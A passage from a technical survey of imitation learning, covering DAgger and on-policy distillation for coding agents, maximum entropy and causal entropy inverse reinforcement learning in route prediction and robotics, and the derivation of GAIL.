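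Li and colleagues trained two learners, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The expert was Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters. In each task, the agent received a real software repository and a description of a bug, and had to submit a patch that passed the project's tests. The learners trained on 2,338 tasks from the SWE-Gym collection.

In each of five rounds, the program ran 512 tasks under DAgger's mixed policy, choosing at random on each turn whether the expert or the learner acted. The expert's probability of acting, β, was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 after that. The program labelled every turn with the expert's action, dropped runs that ended without a valid patch, and trained the learner on the rest with the log loss. In a variant that borrows AggreVaTe's handover, the learner acted for up to 40 turns and the expert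 then finished the task. This variant still trained on the expert's actions rather than on AggreVaTe's cost-to-go.

The comparison included supervised fine-tuning on 684 successful expert runs, on-policy distillation, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards patches for passing the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and on 100 SWE-Gym tasks held out from training. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, of which 466 would run.

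| Training | 4B, SWE-bench | 4B, held-out | 8B, SWE-bench | 8B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 5 | 7.7 | 2 |
| GRPO | 11.6 | 8 | 8.2 | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9 | 15 | 23.4 | 12 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 16 | 26.2 | 16 |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 16 | 27.3 | 17 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 17 | 29.8 | 19 |

DAgger beats on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller learner and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 tasks. With 466 tasks, each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, so either lead alone would be weak evidence. The same ordering at both sizes makes the result more convincing. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, so we can't conclude much about reinforcement learning in general from its poor results.

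Measuring reverse KL in the states the learner reaches is a direct test for covariate shift. Li and colleagues had the 4B learner attempt 100 tasks at several points in training and measured its average reverse KL from the expert in those states. Under supervised fine-tuning, this fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, so further training on the expert's states made the learner less like the expert in the states it reached itself. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 training samples, even though that method minimises this quantity. Li and colleagues attribute the slow start to early runs that fail before reaching anything useful.

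DAgger achieved this without training on the learner's own distribution of states. With β at 0.6, the learner has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting alone for ten turns in a row. A few learner turns in an otherwise competent run may therefore provide enough useful examples of recovery, at least for tasks of this length.

### Letting the expert finish

The main method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a single handover from learner to expert. The learner starts a software task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. The program rewrites the history in the expert's format but does not tell the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to locate a fault, which the expert then found and fixed.

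Running each task to the end makes it possible to apply the project's tests and keep only successful runs. Standard DAgger labels single actions, which unit tests cannot check. However, most of the labelled states then result from the expert's own actions after the handover, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's guarantee does not apply.

They also measured how far cloned learners drift from their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted ten tasks 50 times. An embedding model converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories had similar lists. The experimenters fitted normal distributions to the learner's lists and the expert's at each turn and computed the Fréchet distance between them, which is zero when their means and covariances agree. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and steadily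 after that. Each fit used only ten histories, so the covariances are crude, but the distance between different samples of the expert's own runs stayed very low.

For a learner with 32 billion parameters, the main results on SWE-bench Verified were as follows.

| Training data | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
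| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
| Corrected runs, also training on the learner's turns | 31.8 |
| Corrected runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4 |

The mixture of corrected and full expert runs did better than either kind alone. Training on the learner's turns removed nearly all the gain, even though every run had ended in success. Repetitive runs also did harm, and they too can end in success, because an agent that reads the same file over and over sometimes still solves an easy task. For a learner with 7 billion parameters, the success rate on a smaller benchmark was 13.3% before training, 17% after training without these runs, and 11% after training with them.

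The size of the advantage over cloning is less certain. An earlier model trained only on full expert runs had a published score of 40.2%, about the same as the best result here, but it scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it in their own set-up.

### What the scores cost

On-policy distillation takes little compute because the small model generates the responses, which is the slow step, and the large model only scores them. Each token gets its own score, so a response can also be stopped early and still be used for training. Reinforcement learning usually has to wait for the full response, and the reward then depends only on whether the answer was right.

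*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation for an 8-billion-parameter model that had already cloned a larger one. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800.

Thinking Machines Lab made a similar comparison with cloning. A model fine-tuned on 400,000 expert responses scored 60% on the same competition, and on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolation suggests that cloning would have needed about two million responses to reach 70%, though its trend might not have continued. On that estimate, distillation used a ninth as much computation as cloning would have if the expert's responses already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if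 the expert still had to write them.

A third comparison distilled a model trained by reinforcement learning back into the model that training had started from. Distillation reached the same performance with 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. None of these comparisons includes the computation used to train the expert in the total for distillation. In the third, reinforcement learning had already found the behaviour, so distillation only had to copy it.

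### Merging specialists in open-weight models

Several developers of open-weight models now use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models as well as to make models smaller. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *MOPD* the procedure behind MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter model. They fine-tune one model on general data, make several copies, and train each copy by reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software. The original model then answers prompts from all the fields, and each field's specialist scores the answers in that field. The combined model matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks.

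*MOPD* also compares on-policy distillation with cloning from the same specialists, using a smaller model. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model scored 35.8% and the specialist 51.2%. Cloning reached 45.8% and on-policy distillation 50.4%. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, cloning did better, scoring 81.0% to on-policy distillation's 77.9%. Covariate shift predicts this pattern, since mistakes can compound over the many turns of a software task.

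*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The largest model in the series has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialists and no reward from the environment.

These developers disagree about how much of the expert's distribution to use. *Motif 3* uses only the probability of the token the learner chose. *DeepSeek-V4* calls such estimates noisy and often unstable, and computes the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, its training system stores the expert's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities when needed. Ma and colleagues found that using the expert's 64 most likely tokens did slightly worse than using the chosen token alone. They suggest that the chosen token is enough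 when the expert and learner started from the same model.

### Closed experts and weak learners

On-policy distillation needs the expert's token probabilities, which the developers of closed models generally don't provide. DAgger and expert corrections need only the expert's text, so Lauffer and colleagues could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. However, the expert must write an action for every label, which costs more than reading one the student has written.

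An expert's scores also help little if the learner's responses are too poor or too unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model of a different lineage. The reverse KL started at about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. The learner had improved from 45.4% to 51.5% on the 2025 AIME competition with the specialist, but reached only 45.6% with the stronger expert. When training used the stronger expert's 64 most likely tokens, the score collapsed to 0.9%.

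*Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (Yi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how an expert can give bad advice in a state it would not have reached. In a simulated house, a learner tries to look inside a closed drawer. The expert gives the word "look" a probability of 97.7%, so its feedback supports the mistake. Adding the outcome of the learner's attempt and a record of an earlier successful attempt to the expert's input lowers that probability to 26.8%. Training with such records raised a learner's success rate on ScienceWorld's simulated science tasks from 24.7% to 48.8%, without any change to the expert. Collecting the records requires many additional runs of the expert, but the learner does not need the records once it is trained.

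### Inheriting the expert's faults

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the expert assigns high probability to the learner's behaviour. This protects against a learner that exploits flaws in a reward, but not against flaws in the expert.

Yang and colleagues studied one such flaw in models that answer questions about images, using an expert with 8 billion parameters and a learner with 2 billion. The expert finished 99% of its answers to questions about charts, but only 78% of its answers to geometry problems within the limit of 1,536 tokens. The researchers compared on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning on the expert's correct answers, a set that excludes unfinished ones.

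With 300 training questions about charts, distillation reached 82.6% accuracy, about the same as the 81.6% that fine-tuning reached at its best training length. On geometry, with 900 training problems, the fine-tuned learner scored 48.1% and finished 76% of its answers, while the distilled learner scored 40.2% and finished 63%. Problems that only one of the learners finished accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point gap. Raising the answer limit to 4,096 tokens widened the gap to 10.8 points, so the distilled learner's problem was not just that it needed more tokens to finish.

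On-policy distillation could also make the learner finish fewer answers. When Yang and colleagues started it from the fine-tuned learner, the share of finished answers fell from 76% to 62%, mostly within the first 40 updates. Neither using the forward KL nor computing the loss only on finished answers helped. Fine-tuning on finished expert answers, whether right or wrong, recovered most of the advantage and reached 47.3% accuracy.

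A likely cause is that the expert gave stopping a probability below 0.1% at every position in the learner's unfinished answers, so imitating it there meant continuing to write. The evidence is not conclusive, because hard problems could make both models ramble, and the study covers one model family and two tasks. Still, DAgger helps only when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, and this expert also had trouble finishing.

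One response is to check the expert before using its scores. *Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) does this for each prompt and lets the scores affect the learner only if the expert proves reliable. This method did better than ordinary on-policy distillation in all six single-field comparisons, which covered mathematics, code and instruction following at two model sizes. A program can often check answers in these fields, but in others someone would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

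## Inferring a reward with maximum entropy

Cloning, DAgger and on-policy distillation all return a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, and a planner then turns that reward into a policy. Kálmán posed an early version of the problem in 1964, under the name inverse optimal control.

Route planning shows an advantage of learning a reward instead of a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy has to cover every destination separately. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, point out that the reward can stay the same for all trips, apart from a fixed change at the destination. Their program calculates the reward of each road segment once, stores the results and answers each request with a fast search for the best path, whereas a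 learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive Ng and Russell's condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The value of a state is the expected total reward from following the expert's policy from that state. The condition is that, in every state, the expert's action leads to next states whose average value is at least as high as after any other action. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition.

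In the lane example, the expert steers in both states, so the car is on the lane one step later wherever it started. The values of the two states therefore differ only by their immediate rewards, and the condition reduces to R(on) ≥ R(off). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 5 and 4.99. If rewards can also depend on actions, a reward for steering fits the demonstrations just as well, although a driver maximizing it in the rewired car would stay off the lane. Further demonstrations do not narrow the choice, because the expert steers in all of them.

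Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling a reward or applying reward shaping never changes the optimal policy. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many other differences between rewards do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can find. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also penalised large rewards, so that the chosen reward is non-zero in only a few states. But separation is a poor criterion when the expert is imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues object to maximum margin planning, a later method of this type, because often no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative.

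### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform about as well as the expert without identifying the expert's reward. Each state has a list of features f(s), such as the speed limit and the number of lanes, and the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of them, θ·f(s). The total reward of a trajectory τ is then θ·f(τ), where the feature counts f(τ) are the sums of the features over the states in τ. If the learner's expected feature counts equal the expert's, their expected rewards are equal whatever the weights θ are.

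The lane example needs only one feature, which is 1 on the lane and 0 off it. To keep the numbers round, we leave out the fixed first step and count only the states that the 100 actions lead to. Suppose the expert now slips occasionally and is on the lane for 99 of these 100 steps on average. A learner matches this average if it steers with probability 0.99 at every step, if it steers 99 times and always drifts on the last step, or if it steers throughout 99% of its episodes and drifts throughout the rest. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer any of these learners.

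### The maximum entropy distribution

Ziebart and colleagues choose among the matching distributions by their entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), which measures how evenly a distribution p spreads its probability over trajectories. The distribution with the highest entropy has no preferences beyond those it needs to match the expert's counts. If the dynamics are deterministic, the learner's actions alone decide the trajectory, and the problem is to

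maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f_E and Σ p(τ) = 1,

where f_E is the expert's average feature count. Lagrange multipliers solve it.

1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, with one entry of θ for each feature and μ for the total probability.
2. Set the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero. This gives −log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0.
3. Solve for p(τ). The result is

p(τ) = e^(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

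where Z(θ), the partition function, is the sum of e^(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories.

The multipliers θ turn out to be the weights of a reward. Trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. An expert's mistakes are therefore improbable under this model but not impossible. (Ho and Ermon later described IRL more generally as the dual of matching occupancy measures.)

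The weights that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the demonstrations most likely. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is θ·f_E − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

f_E − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the expert's feature counts minus the counts to expect under the current reward. This likelihood has no misleading local maxima, so a program can start anywhere and follow the gradient uphill.

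In the lane example, θ is the undiscounted reward for each step on the lane. Each action leads onto the lane with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), independently at each step. At θ = 0 this probability is 1/2 and the learner's expected number of steps on the lane is 50, so the gradient is 99 − 50 = 49 and θ rises. The gradient reaches zero when 100e^θ/(1 + e^θ) = 99, which gives θ = ln 99, or about 4.6. The learner then steers with probability 0.99 at every step.

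An expert who was on the lane 90% of the time would give θ = ln 9, or about 2.2. The size of the reward depends on how consistent the expert is, so the same θ can fit an expert who cares little about the lane and one who cares a great deal but steers clumsily.

If the expert is perfect, the gradient becomes 100 − 100e^θ/(1 + e^θ) = 100/(1 + e^θ), which is positive for every θ, so the reward grows without limit. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Subtracting λ|θ| from the log-likelihood with λ = 1 stops the growth where 100/(1 + e^θ) = 1, which is again θ = ln 99. Ziebart and colleagues explain that such a penalty is equivalent to allowing for some uncertainty in the expert's feature counts. Here it lets the learner fall one step short of the expert.

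### The backward and forward passes

Even the lane example has 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories, so no program can add them up one by one. Two sweeps over the states give the same expected counts. Let V_t(s) be the logarithm of the total weight of all ways to continue from state s at step t, with V = 0 after the last step. The backward pass runs from the last step to the first:

1. For each action, compute Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s'), where r(s,a) is the reward for this step and s' is the next state.
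2. Combine the actions: V_t(s) = log Σ_a e^(Q_t(s,a)).
3. Set the policy to π_t(a|s) = e^(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)).

The forward pass then follows this policy from the start:

4. Begin with the probability D₁(s) of starting in each state, and compute D_{t+1}(s') = Σ D_t(s) π_t(a|s) P(s'|s,a), summing over all states s and actions a.
5. Add up the features, weighted by these probabilities, to get the expected counts. Subtract them from f_E, adjust θ by a small step in the direction of the difference, and return to step 1.

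The logarithm of a sum of exponentials in step 2 is a softened version of the maximum over Q that an ordinary planner would take. The backward pass is therefore also called soft value iteration.

With θ = ln 99, the last step in the lane example has Q = ln 99 for steering and Q = 0 for drifting. This gives V = ln 100 and a steering probability of 99/100. Earlier steps add the same future value to both actions, so the steering probability is 0.99 at every step, on or off the lane.

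### Covariate shift and the cost of planning

The maximum entropy learner improves on cloning mainly in its policy for states off the lane. Even if the expert is perfect, with λ at 1, the learner steers back 99% of the time, because the reward is higher on the lane and the dynamics model predicts that steering leads there.

Training also accounts for the states the learner visits, because the forward pass follows the learner's policy rather than the expert's. For the cloned policy that never returns to its lane, a forward pass would reveal the long periods off the lane that do not appear in held-out demonstrations.

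This protection depends on an accurate model and complete features. If the model is wrong, the forward pass predicts the wrong states. If the expert cares about something missing from the features, such as passenger comfort, a learner can match every feature count and still drive badly.

It also takes a lot of computation, because the inner loop repeats both passes at every gradient step. The Pittsburgh road network has about 900,000 possible moves between road segments, so a backward pass of 100 steps takes about 90 million updates for a single destination. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the work by comparing each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes rather than with every possible route. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, exact passes are usually infeasible.

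### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The derivation above assumed deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied e^(θ·f(τ)) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory. This approximation is reasonable when chance has little effect on behaviour, but it can treat random outcomes as if the learner could choose them.

Gleave and Toyer give an example with two routes to a goal. One is long but certain, while the other is a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a very bad state. Suppose the goal has a reward of 1, the bad state has a reward of −100, and there is no discounting. The certain route has weight e¹, and the shortcut has weight ½e¹ when it reaches the goal. When it leads to the bad state, it has almost no weight because the reward is so low. The approximation therefore gives the shortcut a probability of one third,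 although the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5.

The error arises in step 1 of the backward pass, where the approximation averages exponentials of the next state's value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) e^(V(s')).

A large value in one possible outcome dominates this sum, however bad the other outcomes are. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, average the values themselves:

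Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

With this rule, the learner takes the shortcut less than once in 10²¹ attempts.

The corrected rule comes from maximising causal entropy instead of the entropy of the whole trajectory. Trajectory entropy is the randomness of the actions plus the randomness of the dynamics, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of each action, given the states and actions up to that point. An action therefore cannot depend on outcomes that the learner has not yet seen. When the dynamics are deterministic, the two entropies are equal, so the two methods give the same result.

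The policy with maximum causal entropy also has the smallest worst-case log loss of any policy when used to predict behaviour. The worst case covers all behaviours that have the expert's feature counts.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They made five demonstration flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, because no cost has an optimal trajectory that matches such noisy behaviour. The controller that was optimal for the cost learned with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. An imitator can therefore outperform its expert if the expert's mistakes look like noise around a consistent goal.

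### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The first large test of maximum entropy IRL used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Ziebart and colleagues matched the records to the road map and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, covering road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and kinds of turn.

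Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route. The table shows how much of the distance the predicted and actual routes shared, how often they shared at least 90%, and the average log probability of the actual route.

| Model | Distance shared (%) | At least 90% shared (%) | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38 | 43.12 | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29 | 46.56 | – |
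| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30 | 50.37 | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.74 | 50.75 | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79 | 52.98 | −6.85 |

In the action-based model, the probability of a turn increases with the quality of the best route that follows it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. On the return trip, the junctions come in a different order, so the action-based model can give the same routes different probabilities.

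Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning a reward at all. Maximum entropy scored 2.2 percentage points higher on the 90% measure than the best action-based result. Its advantage in log probability is larger, since a difference of 1.06 makes a typical actual route almost three times as likely. This matters when the model is used to predict what drivers will do, for example to infer a driver's likely destination from the first part of a trip.

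### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to the worldwide road network, with 200 million states and 110 million training trips from two weeks. Training the final driving model took 1.4 GPU-years. They compared it with a planner that minimised travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of driving routes that exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain for mopeds and scooters was about 24%, but those data covered only a more limited region.

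Before training the worldwide model, the researchers compared methods in nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of driving routes that matched exactly. The simple reward was a weighted sum of road features. The large reward combined a neural network with a separate adjustable reward for every road segment, which comes to 360 million parameters worldwide.

| Method | Simple reward | Large reward |
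|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | – |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Action-based model | 45.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding Horizon Inverse Planning | 45.5 | 50.3 |

The form of the reward mattered much more than the choice among the three best methods. Moving from the simple reward to the large one raised maximum entropy's score by almost five points, while switching to Barnes and colleagues' Receding Horizon Inverse Planning added only 0.2 more. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument no longer justifies maximum entropy when the reward is a neural network. But the likelihood and its gradient still make sense, and these results suggest that is enough for the method to work.

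The main benefit of Receding Horizon Inverse Planning is its speed. It uses the soft policy for the first few steps away from the recorded route, then follows the single best path to the destination, which takes much less computation to find. With ten soft steps, it trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. Merging road segments that offer no choice of turn helped speed up training further.

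Ordinary maximum entropy training also has a weakness on road networks, where routes have no fixed length and the total weight of all paths can be infinite. Suppose every junction offers two ways to continue and every segment has a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ paths of n segments, each with weight e^(−cn), so the total is finite only if c is greater than ln 2, about 0.69. With a smaller c, the number of paths grows faster with length than their weights shrink. Barnes and colleagues saw large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them by choosing the starting weights and step sizes carefully.

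The rewards for individual segments often corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the program learned a large positive reward for that segment. Such a correction is useful only there. Rewards trained in one region also did worse in others, so the best-performing reward here transfers poorly. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, who may have taken some routes because the app suggested them. Outside researchers cannot check how much this matters because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the data.

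Later route studies have mostly looked for richer rewards. According to *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026), Zhao and Liang (2023) used AIRL to learn a reward that depends on the context of the trip. *Discovering Cyclists' Visual Preferences Through Shared Bike Trajectories and Street View Images* (2024) uses maximum entropy IRL with a neural network to infer what kinds of streets appeal to cyclists. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews the field, covering daily activities as well as routes.

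### Guided cost learning

A road map supplies the dynamics, but a robot handling a plate has no such model. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact sweeps with samples. They use a cost c(τ) instead of a reward, so that p(τ) = e^(−c(τ))/Z. If a controller produces trajectories with known probabilities q(τ), then

Z ≈ the average of e^(−c(τ))/q(τ) over the sampled trajectories.

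The ratio e^(−c(τ))/q(τ) is an importance weight, which corrects for how often the controller produces each trajectory. The same weights give an estimate of the gradient without a model of the dynamics.

The estimate is poor if the controller rarely produces the trajectories that matter. In the lane example with θ = ln 99, nearly all the probability belongs to trajectories with at least 95 steps on the lane. A coin-tosser produces one of these less than once in 10²² episodes. Guided cost learning therefore improves the controller along with the cost:

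1. Run the current controller a few times and add the trajectories to the stored samples.
2. Update the cost so that demonstrations become more likely relative to the weighted samples.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, with a bonus for randomness and a limit on how far it can change.
4. Repeat, and return both the cost and the controller.

This reverses the usual nesting, because the cost changes during a single run of policy training instead of only after each policy is fully trained. But each round needs real or simulated environment steps, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the method is well-founded only for deterministic dynamics.

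Finn and colleagues represented the cost with a neural network. This made IRL more ambiguous, so they added two penalties to limit the ambiguity. One discourages abrupt changes in the cost along a trajectory, and the other encourages the cost to fall steadily as a demonstration approaches its goal. The second penalty suits tasks with a clear end point but would be wrong for tasks without one, such as staying in a lane.

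They tested the method on a two-armed PR2 robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task the robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack, and in the other, pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. A hand-written cost for the first task had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. They compared the method with relative entropy IRL, which also uses samples but does not improve the controller that produces them. The last column gives the success rate of a new policy trained on the finished cost for a new position of the rack slot or cup.

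| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, cost reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Improving the controller during training clearly helped, but the pouring result weakens the case for recovering a reward. The controller worked at new cup positions when the robot kept learning the cost there, but the finished cost usually failed. Finn and colleagues explain that learned costs for complex motions tend to fit the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost for such tasks.

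## Matching the expert's behaviour with GAIL

Finn and colleagues suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost for complex motions. Ho and Ermon went further, arguing that if only the policy matters, a learner can look for it without recovering a cost first. They found that inverse reinforcement learning leads to the policy whose occupancy measure comes closest to the expert's.

### From costs to occupancy measures

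Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for a cost c that makes the expert look better than every other policy. Let H(π) be the causal entropy of a policy and ψ(c) a penalty on the cost function, which prevents overfitting. The method then chooses c to maximise

−ψ(c) + min over π of [Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) − H(π)] − Σ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a),

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The minimum over π is the inner loop, a full reinforcement-learning problem. Ho and Ermon remove it as follows.

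1. Replace each policy by its occupancy measure. A measure is valid if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Each valid measure belongs to one policy, apart from what that policy does in states it never reaches.
2. The valid measures form a convex set, and −H is a convex function of ρ. The whole expression is therefore convex in ρ and concave in c, so the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference.
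3. Put the minimum on the outside. The policy that comes out of IRL followed by reinforcement learning is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π), where ψ*(x) = max over c of [Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c)].

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Its value is the most by which the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's under any cost function, after subtracting the penalty ψ assigns to that function. It acts as a distance between the two occupancy measures, and ψ determines which distance.

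The cost is the dual variable of this matching problem. If ψ is constant, the problem is to maximise H(π) subject to ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair, and c(s,a) is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint for that pair. The reward of ln 99 in the maximum entropy lane example is such a multiplier. It is the reward at which a learner that would otherwise act at random steers exactly 99% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm solves for the policy again after every change to the multipliers, a method known as dual ascent.

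### What the choice of penalty decides

| Penalty ψ(c) | Distance ψ* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Zero for an exact match, infinite otherwise | Exact occupancy matching |
| Zero if c is a sum of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, infinite otherwise | Distance between expected feature counts | Feature matching |
| Zero if c is a weighted average of features, infinite otherwise | Largest excess on any one feature | Game-theoretic apprenticeship learning |
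| An average over the expert's data, given below | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant | GAIL |

Exact matching is impractical with limited demonstrations. In a large environment, most state-action pairs have no recorded visits, so the learner would have to avoid all of them merely because the data are sparse. The feature-based penalties scale to large problems but, like all feature matching, they ignore anything the features leave out.

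GAIL's penalty allows any cost function that is negative everywhere. It is the average over the expert's state-action pairs of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c).

This is lowest at c = −ln 2 and grows without limit as c approaches zero, so it discourages high costs on what the expert does. Writing c as log D, with D between 0 and 1, cancels several terms and turns ψ* into

max over D of [Σ ρ_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a))].

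This is the objective of an ordinary classifier that outputs the probability D that a pair came from the learner. A program can therefore estimate the distance from samples by training a discriminator, without knowing either occupancy measure. The best possible discriminator is

D(s,a) = ρ_π(s,a) / (ρ_π(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a)).

Substituting this into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 ln 2. The divergence is KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), where m is the average of the two measures. It is zero only when the two measures are equal, so GAIL can in principle imitate the expert exactly. Unlike the reverse KL, it also stays finite when the learner visits states the expert never visits.

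### The algorithm

The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy generates state-action pairs.

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that D rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Treat log D(s,a) as the cost of each step, and estimate the total future cost of each action the policy took.
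4. Improve the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far the policy can move at once. An optional bonus λH(π) rewards randomness.
5. Repeat, and return the policy.

Step 4 limits the size of the policy update because estimates from a few rollouts are noisy, and a large update in the wrong direction could ruin the policy. Guided cost learning alternates between updating the cost and the policy in much the same way, although its derivation is quite different.

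Many later papers make D high for the expert instead. This report keeps D high for the learner throughout, so GAIL's reward is −log D.

### The discriminator in the lane example

Suppose the learner starts as the coin-tosser and the expert steers 99% of the time in both states. The best possible discriminator then gives these costs.

| State | Action | Learner's share | Expert's share | D | Cost log D |
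|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | steer | 0.2525 | 0.9802 | 0.205 | −1.59 |
| on | drift | 0.2525 | 0.0099 | 0.962 | −0.04 |
| off | steer | 0.2475 | 0.0098 | 0.962 | −0.04 |
| off | drift | 0.2475 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | −0.0004 |

Steering on the lane has by far the lowest cost. Off the lane, the immediate cost of steering is only 0.04 lower than that of drifting, and noise in the estimates could easily hide the difference. Most of the benefit comes one step later. Steering twice from off the lane has a total cost of −1.62, compared with −0.04 for drifting and then steering. GAIL needs reinforcement learning as well as a classifier because the learner has to take the next state into account.

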